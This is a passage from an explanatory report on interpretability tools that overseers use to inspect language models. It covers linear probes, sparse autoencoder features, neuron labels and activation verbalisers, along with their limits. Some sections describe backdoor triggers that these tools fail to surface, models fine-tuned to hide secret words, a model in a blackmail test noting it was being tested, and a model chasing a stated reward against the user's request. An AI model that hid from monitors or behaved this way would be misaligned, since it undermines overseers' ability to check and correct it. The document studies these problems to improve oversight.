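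*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the effect in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo-2 model, although in some cases the new structure formed early and later decayed. The paper also finds that models often cannot use such a structure flexibly once it has formed. So a view that displays the grid correctly may still overstate what the model can do with it.

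### When "factual" changes sides

Ordinary conversation can have a more troubling effect than artificial word grids. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separates factual answers from false ones. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No".

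An early version of their probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe may have detected whichever answer the model was supposed to give. The team therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the resulting direction stayed correct in that situation.

They then used the improved probe on longer conversations. In one of these, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In another, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other models or people had written these conversations, and the researchers replayed them as if Gemma had taken part. At each stage they measured a margin,

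$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. If a factual answer scores 4 and the false one −3, that question adds 7. If the scores later become −2 and 3, it adds −5.

The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as this table of their accuracy shows:

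| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

An overseer who checked the probe only on general facts would have concluded that it still worked.

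A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness produced a similar reversal. When the researchers replayed an argument between two models, the scores switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one about a conscious language model named Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing, and they are wary of calling this a change of belief.

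The overseer wanted to know whether the answer was actually true, and for that purpose the same score can mean different things at different points in a conversation. The researchers' label may have been too simple, and the direction may always have meant "true according to the current character". Using that label would remove the apparent change of meaning, but it would not make the score a consistent guide to whether the answer was actually true. Interventions can have the same problem. In some of the team's tests, adding the same steering vector at different points changed the model's behaviour in opposite ways.

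The evidence covers only a few conversations and concepts, and most of it comes from one family of models. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B, from another family, reproduced the opposite-day result but answered the subtler questions too unreliably for the other tests. The probe read activations after the answer had appeared, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction caused the answer. These limits matter for estimating how common such reversals are, but they matter less for the narrower point that a label can be right in short tests and wrong in a longer exchange.

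### Dictionaries with different seeds

A fixed image of a model would also require agreement about its features. Astral Codex Ten describes different teams mapping the features of the same AI and reporting different results. Different methods could explain some of this disagreement, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept nearly everything the same. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from, was different.

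The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers could not match features by position. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with exactly one partner in the other dictionary and makes the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if matching by input weights and matching by direction both produced that pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less). Only 42% of the features met both criteria. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

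Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some were interpretable. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone with only that other dictionary would not know that the first feature was missing.

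Earlier studies found features to be more consistent across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that previous work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. They attribute the difference to smaller dictionaries and the type of autoencoder. Standard autoencoders agreed more often than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The 30% figure is therefore specific to one setup, but an overseer cannot assume that a bigger dictionary will be closer to a final list.

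*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of the disagreement. In their tests, the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. As a group, they also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in each run.

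Two dictionaries can divide one region into different features without either being simply wrong, just as two descriptions of a location can use entirely different directions and identify the same place. For example, a point 3 km east and 1 km north of a town can be reached by going 2.8 km north-east and then 1.4 km south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct features from several seeds and obtained more stable dictionaries that explained as much of the variation in the activations.

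This is reassuring for an overseer who wants the main contents of an activation, but less so for one looking for a hidden trigger. An odd string of characters that sets off bad behaviour would also be a rare detail of form, and its feature might have little effect on average but a large effect when the string appears.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also choose how many features a dictionary has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a bigger dictionary only describes the same things in finer detail. It compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

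The researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations better, the new feature had supplied missing information. A feature that made reconstruction worse duplicated information already there, and the researchers could instead swap it for the features it resembled. They found both kinds of feature, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

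The features in a bigger dictionary aren't necessarily more basic, though. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training can favour the nine because it penalises the total strength of active features. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, their total strength is 2. A single "blue square" feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.4.

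Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. One feature for Einstein split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The combined feature is more useful for checking whether a model recognises particular individuals, while the parts are more useful for studying how it connects people with countries. The researchers therefore advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. A dictionary is more like a choice of map projection than a list of what the model contains, though dictionaries lack the exact formulas that convert one projection into another.

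### New versions of the model

Developers often release new versions of a model, and training produces a series of checkpoints. The pages for one version may not fit the next. There is less direct evidence about this than about random seeds. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on measuring what neurons respond to, cites a preprint about a code model whose title gives its finding: "behaviour settles, which neurons carry it does not". If this is common, an overseer cannot use unchanged test scores as evidence that old neuron labels are still correct.

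A small change can matter a great deal if it is in the wrong direction. Let $h$ be an activation vector in the old model and $h + \delta$ the vector for the same prompt after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A probe with weights $w$ then changes its score by

$$w^\top(h+\delta) - w^\top h = w^\top \delta$$

Suppose that $h$ has 4,096 numbers and a length of 100, that $w$ has a length of 1, and that fine-tuning moves $h$ by 2% of its length, so $\delta$ has a length of 2. The score typically changes by about 2/√4,096, or 0.03, if $\delta$ points in a random direction, but by 2 if $\delta$ points along $w$. That is more than the roughly 1.6 that $h$ would typically score on a random direction. Fine-tuning meant to alter refusals may well move activations along directions that matter for refusals, and measuring how much the activations moved overall would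 not reveal this.

Still, related models probably have many features in common. Fine-tuning starts from the earlier model's weights, so neuron 394 in the new version developed from neuron 394 in the old one. A model trained from scratch has no such connection. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, together with their weights, leaves its output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect matching neurons to have the same number in separately trained models. Researchers can look for matching features by running the same text through both models, which Barez and colleagues cover under model diffing.

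Matches between dictionaries also need some caution. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. The shared seed probably explains some of the success of a study that matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Related dictionaries can agree because the models have the same features, because the dictionaries started from the same numbers, or both.

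### Cammarata's claim about neurons

These problems with dictionaries would matter less if researchers didn't need dictionaries. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. He had helped establish the opposite view (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*).

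Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter because an inventive person could find something in common between almost any two objects, but would find it harder to invent an explanation after the fact that also correctly excludes some objects.

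In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but the technical paper has not been published yet.

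He explains the offshoots by a process he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron that detects the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If neurons develop this way, it supports Cammarata's view that their meanings are related. It also means a label that is correct at an early checkpoint can be incomplete at a later one.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but objects to reading it as a rise from 1.7% to 90%. The 1.7% is the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. When Cammarata returned to that model, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the disagreement is mostly about what should count as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability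 research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his example neurons still have more than one meaning.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) independently checks part of the claim by testing how easily the texts that activate one neuron or feature can be told apart from those that activate others. On the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as features from transcoders, the networks used to build attribution graphs. When the test included weaker activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and a neuron's examples tended to form several coherent groups. The paper also finds that many transcoder features correspond closely to single neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) finds that, in the MLPs it studies, many specialised neurons respond mainly to one cluster of inputs.

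On this evidence, Cammarata is probably right that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and Nanda is probably right that "one main job" includes a good deal of variety. For an overseer, neurons would have an advantage as a key to the model's internals because they are part of the model, so nobody has to choose a seed or a dictionary size for them. But the overseer still needs to test a neuron's label in long conversations and after each update.

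Even if we knew what every neuron does individually, we also wouldn't know what they do together. Nanda's joking example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion possible pairs. Nobody could prepare a page for each pair, let alone each larger combination, and finding out which neurons are active together on a new prompt requires running the model.

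### What to store and what to compute

A provider can prepare quite a lot in advance, provided that readers know what it applies to:

| View | Can a provider store it? | What it remains valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | That version of the model |
| Tokens a feature promotes | Yes | That version and dictionary |
| Labels, top examples and density | Yes, as provisional descriptions | That version, dictionary and text collection |
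| Activations for a standard opening | Yes | That version and exactly that opening |
| Attribution graph for a past prompt | Yes | That version, prompt, transcoder and pruning |
| Activations, probe scores or graph for a new prompt | No | |
| Effect of a new intervention | No | |

Many services put the same instructions before every conversation. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the activations for these instructions are the same whatever the user writes afterwards. These activations are the closest thing a language model has to a map tile, because every overseer could use the same stored copy. For 2,000 tokens of instructions in Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream would take up about 8 GB. The user's part of the conversation still needs a new run. If the overseer wants attention scores, the run has to calculate them specially, because serving software normally discards them.

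Every stored view should state the model version it came from, preferably with a checksum of the weights, since companies sometimes reuse a product name. It should also give the inputs, which for a feature page include the text collection and how the provider chose the examples. A graph needs the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions and earlier conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the final question alone may not be enough. A dictionary's entry should give its layer, type, size, seed, training data and reconstruction error. A reader who finds no feature for deception could then at least ask whether another seed or size would have produced one.

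A provider can also quickly check whether old pages still fit a new version. It could keep 100 short passages for each dictionary, record how active the features are on them, and run the passages again after every update. At 100 tokens per passage, one group of Goodfire's processors could handle all 10,000 tokens in under a second. A large difference in activity would be a good reason to withdraw the old labels, while a small one would be weaker evidence in their favour, because the passages might not include the kind of text on which the features had changed.

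## Descriptions of activations in plain words

Feature pages and attribution graphs come in formats chosen before the overseer has a question. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model has concluded that a user is a child depends on an existing page covering it. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to take activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary language. These activation verbalisers require less expertise than any other tool for looking inside a model, but their output is unusually hard to check.

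### From one word to a question

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens, which shows the tokens a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published it in 2020. For the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's final rescaling and the matrix $W_U$ produces the vocabulary scores.

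The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that the intermediate layer represents words along the same directions as the last layer, which may not be true. It also produces only single tokens, so if the vector encoded something like "the user is probably a lawyer", the top tokens might include "legal" or might not be recognisable.

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert the activation into a prompt for a copy of the model, which responds in free text without having been trained for the task. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, adds this training. The researchers give a model an instruction, such as "Talk like a pirate", and record its activations during a conversation. They insert these into the copy, ask "What is the assistant's tone?" and train it to give the right answer, which they know because they wrote the instruction.

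### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider mixture of tasks, hoping that they would then handle questions unlike any in the training data. The prompt to an oracle gives the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

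$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The fraction scales $v_i$ to length one without changing its direction, and the factor in front then scales it to the length of $h_i$. If $h_i$ has length 50 and $v_i$ has length 400, the software divides $v_i$ by eight before adding it. One oracle can therefore accept vectors from different layers, or the difference between two vectors, without separate calibration.

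The training data has three parts. The first is Pan and colleagues' questions about hidden instructions. The second is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, the oracle gets the activations of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and must write the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so its examples can come from any text. The full set has about a million examples, and training Qwen3 8B on it took ten hours of H100 processor time.

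The tests used models trained to have certain traits. Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded the models' activations on prompts that did not contain the word, then asked the oracle directly what the word was. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma, yet it answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%.

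Methods that didn't use the model's internals also did well. The strongest was having the model continue a user message that began "The secret is", which beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

In a fourth test, the researchers took models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers could usually name the subject of the advice. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as when it used an earlier technique that needed about 100 trial runs to tune.

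A score of 21% is impressive for a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, but about four in five answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues write that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because its training did not teach it to express doubt. An overseer who did not already know the secret would have little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

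An oracle also needs somebody to think of the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

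$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

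The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. This training could not start from two unmodified copies of the model, because the verbaliser initially wrote nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. So the team first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both parts on these lists gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The tone of the descriptions, and perhaps some of their habits of interpretation, therefore come from Claude's guesses about what models represent.

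One test used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completes with a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, about half of the new second lines ended in "mouse" or "house". The description therefore had some connection to what the model did next, though an edit that repeats "mouse" might simply promote that word.

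A second edit avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public interface.

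### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says that the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests only whether the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether the description is true.

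False descriptions can still allow perfect reconstruction. Suppose that a model produces only two activations, one for prompts about Texas and one for prompts about Ohio. The verbaliser wrongly describes the first as "a recipe for banana bread" and the second as "a letter about pears". The reconstructor can learn which activation goes with each phrase, so the loss falls to zero and the FVE is 1.

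Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by rewording descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information it used depended on the exact choice or order of words. These tests can't expose a false statement that survives translation, though. For example, if the verbaliser used "banana bread recipe" to identify Texas, "recette de pain à la banane" would identify it just as well.

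Descriptions of Opus's activations sometimes included statements that the model thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more of these statements on safety tests than on real use, and fewer after they made the test prompts more realistic. They could also raise or lower the number by steering. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a representation of "artificial-looking prompt" would produce all three results. The results therefore don't establish that the model has a belief about being tested. This may not matter much to an overseer who only wants to compare two test suites, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know why a model behaved well.

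Text also carries little information. A 100-token description can carry at most about 1,700 bits, at up to 17 bits per token. A single residual vector in Llama 3.1 405B takes up 262,144 bits, about 150 times as many. Real English is predictable, so 100 tokens of it carry closer to 400 bits.

It is therefore a little surprising that reconstruction works at all. If the numbers in a vector varied independently, each with a normal distribution and the same variance, then any description would need at least

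$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}$$

bits for each number. An FVE of 0.75 would take one bit each, or 16,384 bits for a vector of Llama's width. The descriptions run to about 500 tokens, which can carry at most 8,500. They can succeed because activations are far from independent numbers, and because the reconstructor is a language model that can recompute much of an activation from a hint. Given the words "a poem about a rabbit", it produces roughly the vector that such a poem would have produced.

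Quoting the prompt is therefore an easy way to earn a good score without interpreting anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find descriptions that repeat sentences from the input. Their training texts were too long to quote in full, but a short prompt would fit in a description.

### Writing text that the model can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, turn this shortcut into the purpose of the tool. Their generator receives a direction $v$ and writes an example text $x$ instead of a description. The software runs that text through the original model and scores it by how closely any token's activation $h_t(x)$ points along $v$:

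$$s(v,x) = \max_t\,\cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

Anyone with the model can repeat the check in one forward pass, without a second network to judge the text. A text can still score high if it shares only part of what the direction stands for, so an overseer should read several examples before naming the direction.

The team trained one generator for Qwen3.6 27B on English web text and on features from a sparse autoencoder. On new activations, a single attempt by the generator reached an average similarity of 0.80, after subtracting what all activations have in common. The best match in a search of 10 million tokens of ordinary text reached 0.60. The researchers also built steering vectors for 334 known concepts and had a language model pick the right concept from ten options, given eight texts for each vector. It succeeded 95.8% of the time with the generator's texts and 92.8% with descriptions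 from a natural language autoencoder, a difference too small to show which is better. With the search results, it succeeded 61.4% of the time.

An overseer can learn more from the generator's failures. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small backdoors into the model that each made it write certain words after a trigger. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or dogs, 69% of the texts generated from the matching direction named it, but none did when the trigger was a three-digit code. The search of ordinary text did slightly better on codes, at 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had worried that some information in activations might be impossible to put into words, and had given backdoor triggers as a possible example.

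The texts also resemble one another too much. A language model that wrote feature labels from these texts recognised only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% when it wrote them from ordinary text.

### A shared workspace

Words may be able to capture only some parts of an activation. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published their finding under the title *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the theory is that a model keeps information for its current task in a "workspace" within the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues read this workspace as lists of tokens with a method they call the J-lens.

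De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared several tools on the same prompts. Some prompts were short passages about a theme they never named, such as a woman who keeps a ration book in a drawer (war). Others needed an unstated middle step, such as "The large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair' appears on the state flag of", where the step is "bear". The table shows how often each tool's output contained the missing word.

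| Method | Unnamed theme | Unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| Activation inversion | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| J-lens, eight layers | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| J-lens, one layer | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of ordinary text | 8.8% | 31.5% |
| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% |

The autoencoder wrote about four times as much text as the inversion tool, so it had more chances to include the right word. A stricter count subtracted the rate at which a judge credited each tool with another prompt's answer. This narrowed the gap on themes to 38% against 31%.

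If the theory is right, verbalisers may work best on what a model has in its workspace and miss processing that never enters it. But the table is weaker support than it looks, because a verbaliser that recovered the riddle about the bear from the activation could solve the riddle itself instead of reading the answer from the activation.

### Is the verbaliser reading or guessing?

The main objection to all these tools is that the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, may answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. For example, a verbaliser might receive an activation from the words "United States", be asked about currency and answer "dollar". The model under study may have represented the dollar, or the activation may have revealed only the country and the verbaliser supplied the rest. Mutual information can't distinguish these cases, because an activation that identifies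 the country also determines the currency for anyone who knows geography. In the second case, the overseer learns nothing that the prompt did not already show.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalisers convey privileged information, meaning anything that an overseer can get from a model's internal state but not by prompting it. They began with six sets of questions that earlier papers had used to show that verbalisers work, such as which sport an athlete plays. A verbaliser trained on LatentQA's data answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and untrained Patchscopes answered 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama, given only the text of the prompt and the question, also answered 64% correctly. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy answered 68% correctly and the verbaliser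 61%.

A further experiment tested whether a verbaliser could be working from a recovered prompt. A separate model, trained to rebuild the input text from one layer's activations, passed the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model. This method matched or beat the verbaliser on four of the six sets and did worse on the two about athletes. High scores on such questions therefore show that the prompt can be recovered from the activations, which was not in dispute.

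A fair test needs facts that the model under study knows and the verbaliser does not. Li and colleagues made up people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama on their biographies. The prompts mentioned a person's name but not the answer. In the first version the attributes suited the names, so a reader could guess some of them. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used invented names and invented attributes. These are the scores for home country:

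| Version | Prompt text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the shuffled people, the verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. Without this test, its 72% on the first version would have looked like excellent evidence that it was reading the activations.

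Finally, they reversed the setup by teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser and giving it activations from a Llama that had never seen those facts. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. The size of the effect is uncertain because the verbaliser had learned a version of the facts with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing among them could score 10% or more.

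### Replies and later controls

A score of zero can mean either that the verbaliser failed to read the fact or that the fact was not in the activations it received. For example, a model may look up a person's favourite food only when asked about food. Karvonen and colleagues raise this point about their own version of the test, which used shuffled attributes. Their fine-tuned models answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge was brittle. Li and colleagues' probes also did poorly in a follow-up test, scoring 18% to 38%.

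Even so, Activation Oracles got about 14% right on three open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracles had never trained on these people, and the attributes were shuffled, so guessing from the name would not help. This suggests that verbalisers do more than guess. The secret-word game also supports this, because nothing in the prompt or in the original Gemma reveals which of the 20 copies is hiding "gold". But verbalisers read new facts unreliably, and an answer they guessed looks the same as one they read from the activations.

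The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder starts from the weights of the model under study, so it also starts with that model's knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a Claude model trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, and some of the descriptions named the study. Because the verbaliser had inherited that knowledge, the descriptions are good evidence that the model had learned about the study, but much weaker evidence that it was using the knowledge at that moment.

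Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a control that earlier tests lacked. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's first language was, using either the document or only descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in it. The model did better with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question. If the verbaliser had merely recovered the text, its descriptions should not have been more useful than the document itself.

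This is the best available answer to Li and colleagues' first test, with two reservations. First, the verbaliser was trained extensively to describe things, and Bazzani and Mossing did not compare it with a model trained for as long on plain text. Second, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions, so an overseer with a transcript and a stronger model might not need the activations for such questions.

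Karvonen and colleagues later found that several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing, who report this result, suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

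In their experiments, scores on every test improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept getting better, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. One likely reason is that the verbaliser drops details an overseer would want, making room for whatever helps reconstruction most, such as quotations from the input. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore end up with a worse tool for inspection.

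### Invented details and irrelevant truths

One kind of error in descriptions of activations is an invented detail, which anyone with the original passage can catch. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser described a passage on Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

A tool that describes activations in words may answer "dollar" for an activation from "United States". The answer is factually correct, so checking it against the prompt or an encyclopaedia would not turn up an error. But if the model was not representing money at all, the answer reveals nothing about the model's computation. Only an intervention, such as activation patching, could determine whether the model was representing money. A tool can become more factually accurate while producing more of these true but irrelevant answers.

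Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check descriptions against the source text for invented details. Broad claims about a passage's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether any single claim was true. Recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because the same verbaliser produces every description from similar activations.

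All these checks test statements about the input. Nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning against a known answer, so their error rates are unknown. Direct questions may make the descriptions less reliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbaliser into one that answers questions, rewording a question could shift its scores by ten percentage points. Asked about a model's response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The verbaliser can use the wording of a question to produce a plausible answer, but it has no such cue when it remarks unprompted that the user seems to be Russian.

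Bazzani and Mossing made the verbaliser's claims substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model judged claims about the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, because noncommittal claims are rarely false. The reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text, so it does not directly discourage claims that are true but irrelevant.

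### Cost and upkeep

A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, and a person would need well over 200 hours to read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat about 10,000 tokens as the practical limit for a transcript and sample from longer ones.

Sampling tokens can miss the important moment in a response. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each response mentioned testing less often than the responses did. Even descriptions from the tokens next to such a statement did not mention testing.

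Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for finding passages where Qwen had made up a record, because the signal ran through the whole passage. It worked badly for secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply. An overseer would need to know roughly how long the suspicious part lasts before choosing how many tokens to average.

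*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in FVE. Because FVE is an average, it could still hide a change in something narrow, such as refusals.

Training a new autoencoder is expensive but possible outside the largest companies. The reinforcement stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Training also requires the model's weights, both to record activations and to provide the two starting copies. Anthropic has released autoencoders for several open models, which anyone can try through Neuronpedia.

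## What outside overseers are permitted to see

Probes, attribution graphs and verbalisers all need a model's activations. Anyone with enough hardware can get these from an open model, but the owner of a closed model decides what outsiders may see. Most outside evaluators have had to judge closed models by their answers. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let a few of them work inside the companies, on terms that vary widely between evaluators.

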